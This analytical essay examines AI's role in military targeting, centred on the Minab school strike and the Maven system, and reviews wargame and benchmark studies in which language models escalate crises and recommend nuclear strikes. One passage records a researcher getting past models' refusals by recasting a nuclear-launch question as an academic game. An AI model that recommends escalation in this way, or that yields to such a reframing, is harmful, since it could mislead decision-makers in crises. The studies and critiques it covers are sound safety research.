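On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

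In the spring, nobody outside the investigation could say whether Maven had nominated the school as a target. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) summarised Washington Post reporting in which a former senior defence official warned against assuming it had, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. The preliminary explanation was an intelligence error about the location.

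In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation gave Bloomberg a fuller account. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst logged changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day.

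Maven therefore handled the target, but the mistake about the building was already in the data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The site might have reached the first-day list without Maven, since the Guard's naval force was already a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign.

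The officials' account suggests that three of the conditions were poorly met. The administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Independent information existed in the analyst's note and in commercial satellite images, but the note never reached the targeting database. Some Centcom personnel also misunderstood how Maven could fail, and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

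Some users relied on the software to catch old data, while the supplier regarded the data as the government's job, so neither side thought it had to do the checking. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it said that it had already caught some anomalies. Whether it would have caught the error at Minab depends on which data it could search, because the main database contained the same wrong label.

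Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts. The full report will need to address whether anyone in the process doubted the target and could have removed it from the list.

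UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by October, when *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials planned to delay them until after the elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. That month David Petraeus, a former head of Centcom, said he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

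Petraeus may well be right, but a person could have approved a strike on a Revolutionary Guard facility without deciding the crucial question of whether the building was one. According to the officials, people supplied the target and reviewed the list, so Minab was not a machine-only decision. However, the review apparently never checked the old classification against recent images of the site.

### What an approval button proves

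The US government has said publicly that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the steps leading to a strike.

Witnesses at the Tom Lantos hearing on 16 September 2026 challenged the idea that human approval is enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. She gave no new evidence about Iran, but the Patriot crew are a good example of her point because they had the power to hold fire but almost no basis for refusing.

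People may still have control over a weapon when no one approves each attack. A crew that sets the criteria for its ship's close-in defences could have more influence over the result than a commander who approves a thousand targets in a day. For a planned strike, investigators should identify the last point at which someone had the time and evidence to remove a target, and who was responsible at that point.

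### The case that AI improves the decision

Defenders of these systems reply that AI can give people more time to think. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, as saying that the tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Gupta cites, accepts that AI can help people combine information, see more of the context and reduce harm to civilians, provided it informs human judgment rather than replacing it.

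The benefit depends on what a headquarters does with the time it saves. Suppose software saves ten staff officers six hours each. Spread over 1,000 targets, those 60 hours add less than four minutes per target, but concentrated on the 50 most doubtful targets, they add 72 minutes each. The staff then need a reliable way to tell which targets are doubtful. Minab would not have looked doubtful to anyone who saw only the database. A headquarters could also use the saved time to strike more targets, and the order for an overwhelming first day pushed staff to do so.

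Defenders also point out that a quick final approval may follow years of vetting, which is a good answer to any calculation that counts only the last few minutes. An airfield that analysts have watched for a decade does not need an hour of fresh thought on the morning of the attack. But old vetting loses value as places change. If 1 per cent of the sites on a list of 1,000 changed their use each year and nobody updated the files, about 96 would be out of date after ten years. The Minab site had probably been on target lists for years, which made a new check more necessary.

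Staffs without AI also strike the wrong targets. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency and the databases meant to protect embassies were out of date. One intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab, and no AI recommended the embassy. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. These cases show that removing Maven would not remove the danger of stale or mistaken intelligence.

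The useful comparison is between error rates with and without AI, but the number of strikes also matters. If an unaided staff chooses the wrong target in 2 per cent of 100 strikes, it hits two wrong targets. If software halves that rate but allows 1,000 strikes, the staff hits ten. A commander might argue that the larger campaign saves lives overall by ending the war sooner, but that claim would need separate evidence.

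There is little public evidence that AI has lowered the error rate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced, with no sign that it had reduced harm. This counts against confident claims of greater precision, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began.

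War on the Rocks instead argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so they should agree which judgments must stay human and use AI to strengthen the checks as well as to find targets. In the blockade, software could search every database for evidence that a proposed target had changed its use, and hold back any target without a recent image. People would then spend their time on the conflicting evidence it found. This would be better than asking an officer to approve a list faster, as long as the checking software used different data from the software that produced the list.

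### Records that would settle the dispute

A force could show that its approvals were decisions by keeping a record for each of the four conditions.

| Condition | Record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | When each reviewer opened and approved each target | Whether difficult targets received longer reviews |
| **Independent information** | The sources each reviewer opened, with the date of the latest image or report | Whether anyone checked the recommendation against separate and recent data |
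| **Understanding of failure** | Results of exercises in which trainers planted known faults | Which kinds of error reviewers find and miss |
| **Freedom to refuse** | Every refusal, the reason for it and any later reversal | Whether refusals changed the outcome |

A rejection rate alone does not show whether reviewers are judging the targets. Suppose a machine errs on 5 per cent of targets, and reviewers reject 40 per cent of the errors and 2 per cent of the sound recommendations. They would reject 3.9 per cent of all recommendations. Reviewers who rejected targets at random could produce the same figure. Trainers could distinguish the two groups by planting 50 false targets, of which careful reviewers would catch about 20 and random ones about two. The trainers would have to keep the false targets in an exercise system that could not send them to a weapon.

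For Minab, the most useful records are the version of the site's file that entered Maven, the reasons the software displayed for recommending the site, any change in its priority, and who reviewed it and when. These would show whether Maven raised the site's priority or only passed it on. To learn whether AI makes targeting more accurate in general, investigators would also need the results of many comparable strikes, with and without AI, including successful ones. Joe Chapa, an ethicist who testified at the September hearing, discussed auditing decisions afterwards, which works only if staff keep these records at the time.

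The US military has not always been able to produce them. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when journalists and others pressed the Department of War about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Congress is considering defence bills that would compel the release of the Minab report, and the House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

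## Do AI models escalate more readily than people?

The mistake at Minab was about what one building was used for. Bad strategic advice could do more harm, because it could widen a war or, between nuclear powers, start a nuclear one. Since 2024 researchers have tested for this danger by putting language models in simulated crises. The models often escalated, and sometimes used nuclear weapons. But only one of the main studies compared them with people playing the same game, and it found both similarities and differences. Later work suggests that the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt can matter more than which model plays.

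### The first simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. Each model could choose actions ranging from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and software generated the consequences. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which extends the method to legal and moral risks, describes a scoring system that tracked how far each model escalated over time.

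*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and that some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for 12 newer models. These simulations had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have escalated less.

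*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with AI models in a wargame. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams (an earlier version of the paper covered 107 experts). The game was set in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. Each team advised the US president in two moves. It first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. It then planned what to do after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, later played the same game. Each model simulated a discussion among six players, and the researchers ran 80 games for each configuration.

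The models and the experts agreed on a good deal. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine. Both groups responded to whether China wanted to escalate, and neither responded to how accurate the new weapon was said to be. These results may overstate the agreement, because a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. If half of 48 teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

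Only some of the differences between the models and the experts were towards escalation. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. There was no clear pattern in the second move. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models *can* be more aggressive than people. Payne's later summary, that they were significantly more aggressive, goes further than these results.

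The models were worst at imitating the variety of human players. Whether a simulated team consisted of pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and team members hardly ever argued. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when it was given the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list. All three models are now old, so the study is better evidence about how to run such a comparison than about current systems.

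### How Payne's nuclear crises worked

In 2021 Payne wanted armed forces to keep AI out of strategy. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash would act as strategists. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a scenario loosely based on the Cold War. Alpha had better technology and far more warheads, while Beta had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

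Each turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from 30 options, based on the "escalation ladder" of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and the last ten ranged from nuclear signalling to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the written descriptions.

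The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. If a model chose any nuclear option, even a signal, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

### Deadlines

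Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games between two copies of the same model. The other rows count both sides of those games, so each model has 14 appearances.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
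| **Wins with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Reached 450 or higher (limited nuclear use)** | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| **Reached 850 or higher (threat to destroy cities)** | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| **Reached 1,000 (strategic nuclear war)** | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident | 1 of 14 |

Claude's win rate fell from 100 per cent in games without a deadline to 33 per cent in games with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent. This was mostly because GPT-5.2 escalated more. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on the ladder, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's hardly changed. Claude lost four deadline games, three of them to GPT-5.2.

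In one game against Gemini with a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident escalated them to strategic nuclear war. In a 40-turn game against itself without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling.

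The evidence that GPT-5.2's escalation changed under a deadline is stronger than the evidence that its win rate did. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 escalated to 450 in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 2 times in 100, compared with about 6 in 100 for the gap in its win rate.

The deadline may not have caused the change, because the two groups of games also used different scenarios. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with one included a scenario in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime and another in which players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would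 separate them.

A fixed last turn also changes which moves make sense, because nothing that happens afterwards counts. GPT-5.2 was losing a contest for mineral deposits when the last turn came, and its reasoning was that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In a real crisis, the victim could retaliate the next day. The result is still a warning for planners, because officials often set deadlines. If ministers in the blockade told their software that the island would run out of food in 12 days, staff should repeat the question without the date and see whether the advice changes.

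### What the 95 per cent figure means

Some press reports said the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the games, and others said they had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), contains both claims. Despite its headline, Payne says in the text that tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller weapons used against military targets, were used in 95 per cent of games.

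Payne's paper also gives both figures. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical use in 95 per cent. Each percentage corresponds to 20 of the 21 games.

The figure for signalling is sound, but the figure for tactical use is too high. Payne counted every action numbered 450 or above as tactical use. Action 450 is limited nuclear use, but 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when such threats came before any nuclear use. If those were three separate games in which nobody later used a nuclear weapon, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

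Accidents raised the figure too. A nuclear threat aimed at the opponent's forces is number 350, one rung below limited use, so any accident turned that threat into a strike. With a 10 per cent risk of an accident each time, a model that made ten such threats would have a 65 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at least once without choosing to. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne does not report in how many games a model chose to use a nuclear weapon.

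The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes the related complaint that two of the three strategic nuclear wars came from accidents, which raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Only Gemini chose such a war deliberately. Payne reports this, but also writes in one place that GPT-5.2 had proved willing to reach 1,000. The critique also points out that the simulated accidents could only escalate. Real accidents can also reduce violence, for example when a missile fails to launch or an order never arrives.

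Counting by game also gives a more alarming figure than counting by decision. According to the critique, no model chose an action of 450 or above in more than 11 per cent of its turns. The games had two players and averaged almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games that long would include it. The per-game figure is the better guide to what a model might do over a whole crisis, but it can be compared only with other per-game figures.

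### What the game rewarded

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory option any of them took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. When models reduced violence, they did so without giving anything up. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in.

The rules of the games are a simpler explanation for part of this behavior. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and territory decided the winner. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score, so a government that lost a city but held the disputed land was ahead. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, backing down would make allies defect, and the first-strike scenario told each leader that success required "decisive nuclear action". Because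 conceding would have been bad play in these games, a model's choice not to concede is little evidence of whether it would advise a real government to do so.

The game's rules rewarded escalation, but they cannot explain everything, since models escalated to very different degrees under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself never went above 125.

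Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against any use of nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, has little influence on the models. This compares models in a game with presidents and generals in real crises, who knew that cities might be destroyed and could settle without anyone counting it as a defeat. People playing Payne's game would have known that nobody could die. No people played it, so it is unknown whether they would have used nuclear weapons less than the models did or just as often.

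### Where the escalation comes from

In April 2026 two specialists in nuclear wargames replied to Payne in War on the Rocks. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames are a way to study human judgment, so a game between language models teaches us about language models and very little about how people would fight. They are also unsurprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

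This is plausible but hard to test, because companies do not disclose what they train their models on. By itself, it also doesn't explain why some models are so much more restrained than others. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. On this view, the training makes the model reluctant to use violence, but a deadline can overcome that reluctance. Payne says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation. Panda and Reddie say Payne blames the training for the escalation, but Payne uses it to explain the restraint.

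League and Dawson (2026), of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players may escalate because of the goal a game gives them. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

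League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they admit that they cannot tell which of its features mattered. Their players described their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying whether the game sets the goal and whether players choose their moves from a list. If nuclear use rose when the game set the goal, both with and without a list, the goal would be the more likely cause.

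Such a result would not be very reassuring, because a government that consults a model about a crisis will normally give it a goal. In the blockade, the ministers' aim is to reopen sea access without widening the war. If a staff officer shortened this to "reopen sea access", the model would get much the same instruction that led to nuclear use in League and Dawson's third version. The limit on escalation is part of the aim, so every prompt has to include it.

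Models may also repeat history instead of analysing the current situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game. A model that behaved this way in a nuclear crisis might follow the pattern of a famous Cold War confrontation even if the present crisis was different.

### Leaders and advisers

Payne's models played leaders, and their choices took effect without human approval. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is proposing to give a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but models already advise the people who plan strategy. A leader can refuse a reckless recommendation, so a model's record as a leader does not show what would happen if it only gave advice.

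*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest test of models as advisers. It turns 151 scenarios about nuclear policy into 9,514 prompts by changing which country is deciding and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

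No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, but it advised against cooperating on arms control about 70 per cent of the time.

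The models often changed their advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff that asked only once would not see the variation, and one that wanted support for a threat could keep asking until it got some. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 30 per cent of the time, five attempts have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one. Headquarters should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand and show leaders every answer.

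The recommendations also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the answers they examined for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The extra sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The increase was significant for only three models.

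The benchmark's questions have no right answers, and there are no human answers to compare with the models'. Its multiple-choice format leaves out much of what a good adviser would suggest. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation and 39 per cent of other answers, often to attach conditions to a listed option.

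In a different kind of test, Touchent (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026) told nine models that they were advising one of two invented nations in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and a launch would win at once. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Some models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

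GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of its runs, whether its side was losing, level or already winning. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 97 per cent of runs when its side was losing, 93 per cent when the sides were level and 40 per cent when its side was already winning. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 90, 17 and 0 per cent. When its side was already winning, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. A staff officer who adds such an instruction to get a readable explanation could therefore also change the advice.

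GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | What the task rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jensen and colleagues** | Adviser | Nothing in particular | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| **Payne, no deadline** | Leader | Territory | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| **Payne, with a deadline** | Leader | Territory by a fixed turn | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
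| **Touchent** | Adviser | Winning at once, with no retaliation | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs |

The rows measure different things: one counts answers to single questions, two count whole games and one counts final moves. But GPT-5.2's results as an adviser alone range from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent. Giving a model an advisory role does not make its advice restrained, though a person can still reject it. How much protection that provides depends on the person. Volunteers and wargame players in earlier experiments often accepted faulty advice from a machine, although none of them was deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

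### A fair comparison with people

Some older evidence suggests that machines escalate more than people. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early attempts by the US military to replace human players in wargames with computer models. The computer models played more "rationally" but also used nuclear weapons more. Those programs worked very differently from language models.

Research on simpler games shows that models and people often play differently. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen studies that compared them, all of which found at least one difference. In one, models did well when a game rewarded self-interest but badly when it required coordination. That would matter in a crisis, because two sides that both want to back down have to coordinate, and the first to back down takes a risk. But that study used GPT-4 and other older models, and its games were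 far simpler than a crisis between states.

A fair test would have experts and current models play the same game, with the same prompts, options and accidents. Researchers could use Payne's game if its scoring also counted deaths and allowed both sides to gain from a settlement. They would have to run each scenario with and without a deadline, and with and without an order to win. If people used nuclear weapons in 50 per cent of games and a model did so in 70 per cent, a study would need about 93 games with people and 93 with the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A model can play that many in hours, but recruiting enough experts would take years unless each team faced a scripted opponent instead of another team.

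Human players would also be an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson point out, wargames make people readier to act than they would be in real life. A model could therefore match the experts and still be too aggressive for a real crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract scenarios reveal little about how real crises escalate, so it tests models on a detailed scenario of a conflict over Taiwan in 2030 that draws on exercises with human players. Detail makes a scenario more useful to planners, but it also gives a model more familiar names and doctrines to repeat.

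An armed force choosing a planning tool has an easier problem, because it only needs to know how one system behaves in its own setting. It could give its officers and the software the same 50 crises and record how often each recommends a step that independent judges consider escalatory. It could then show the officers the software's advice and see whether their recommendations change. If officers who would have proposed talks in a blockade instead proposed strikes on the rival's harbours, the tool would be making escalation more likely, even though people still made every decision.

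## How automated decisions interact between rivals and across levels of war

A test that gives one side's officers and software the same crises leaves out the rival's reactions, which help determine whether a crisis escalates. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a wargame about Taiwan in which China invaded after an AI version of the US National Security Council responded with measured steps. China backed down against a less cautious human council, which escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. One game against each council proves little, but it illustrates why a government cannot predict the course of a crisis from its own behaviour alone.

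Suppose the ally and the rival take turns, and the ally always answers with a move 1.2 times as severe as the rival's last one. If the rival answers at 0.7 times, each full exchange multiplies the severity by 0.84 and the crisis fades. If the ally keeps the same rule but the rival also answers at 1.2 times, each exchange multiplies the severity by 1.44, and after ten exchanges the moves are about 38 times as severe as at the start. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the possibility that a weak answer invites a harder attack, as it may have done in the Taiwan game. In this model, both sides' rules determine whether the crisis grows, and speed determines only how many exchanges happen before someone can stop it.

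### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored such interactions in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its wargame was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies used large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but this hardly mattered because the carrier had barely been modernised. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

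China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

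Much of this was inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not see. (In accidental escalation, the act itself is unintended.) Sinking an empty cargo ship may have looked low-risk because nobody died, but it led to a hunt for crewed submarines.

RAND sorted forces by whether people or machines mainly make the decisions and which are mainly present at the front. It considered escalation least likely when people decide and machines are at the front, because people can pause and losing a drone gives less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. It considered escalation most likely when machines decide and people are at the front. In the game, Japan and the United States were close to the safer mix and China was close to the more dangerous one. But the safer mix left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate.

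The safer mix also depends on a working radio link between people and their machines. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players fought small ground battles between American and Russian forces under rules that included jamming. Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. An armed force that wants to keep people in charge of its machines will therefore face pressure to let the machines act alone when the link fails.

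RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding and cheap unmanned targets seem to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans misread the one-destroyer blockade, and both they and the Japanese tolerated several provocations before deciding to sink the submarine. One exploratory game cannot separate these causes.

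The findings on signalling are also mixed. Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, but the autonomous missile defences around the Senkakus had no visible effect on China. RAND suggests that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. If so, having a crew makes a deterrent more convincing but also makes its loss harder to ignore. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

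### Uncertainty about a rival's software

*Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test, which CSIS ran in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players represented Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. One group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in decisions.

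Everything else was the same for both groups, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had fixed beforehand. Players first responded to a crisis by choosing three options from a list of 24. Purple then fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the last round it struck military targets across both countries, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

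The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, or in the average severity of their first response. They also chose to attack similar parts of Purple's military network and rated the nuclear risk similarly. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, reasoning that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

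For their opening signals, the players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of action 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice weak signals. The uninformed group chose mid-level actions more often (23 times against 14) to test what Purple could do. CSIS suggests that probing a rival to reduce uncertainty about its AI could itself cause inadvertent escalation. Geist and Lohn (2018) similarly argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a system's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe about it as on what it can do.

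With about 15 players in each group, the test could easily have missed even a large difference, such as 30 per cent of one group choosing an option and 70 per cent of the other. The one positive finding could be due to chance, because six independent comparisons would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result even if knowledge of Purple's AI made no difference.

The CSIS games tested uncertainty about a rival's AI rather than the effect of having AI, because Purple had AI in both versions. This weakens CSIS's claim that its results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Purple also followed a script and could not react to Green. The games are useful evidence about how experienced people approach a rival whose AI capabilities are unknown, but they cannot show whether two automated systems would escalate in response to each other.

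### Automation as a commitment

The players who switched to autonomous settings to show resolve followed reasoning that Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, developed during the Cold War. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A leader can make the threat more believable by giving up some control. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

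*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) applies this to what Schelling called a "little black box", a device that would start a war automatically if the enemy crossed a stated line. The more automatic the response, the less the enemy gains by testing the leader's nerve. Schelling also described a less absolute "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader takes steps that could lead to war through a loss of control.

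A short calculation shows when such a device would work. Let *V* be what the target gains by crossing the line and *L* what it would lose in a nuclear attack. The chance of an attack is *p* if the target crosses the line and *q* if it does not. Backing down is the better choice when:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *V*

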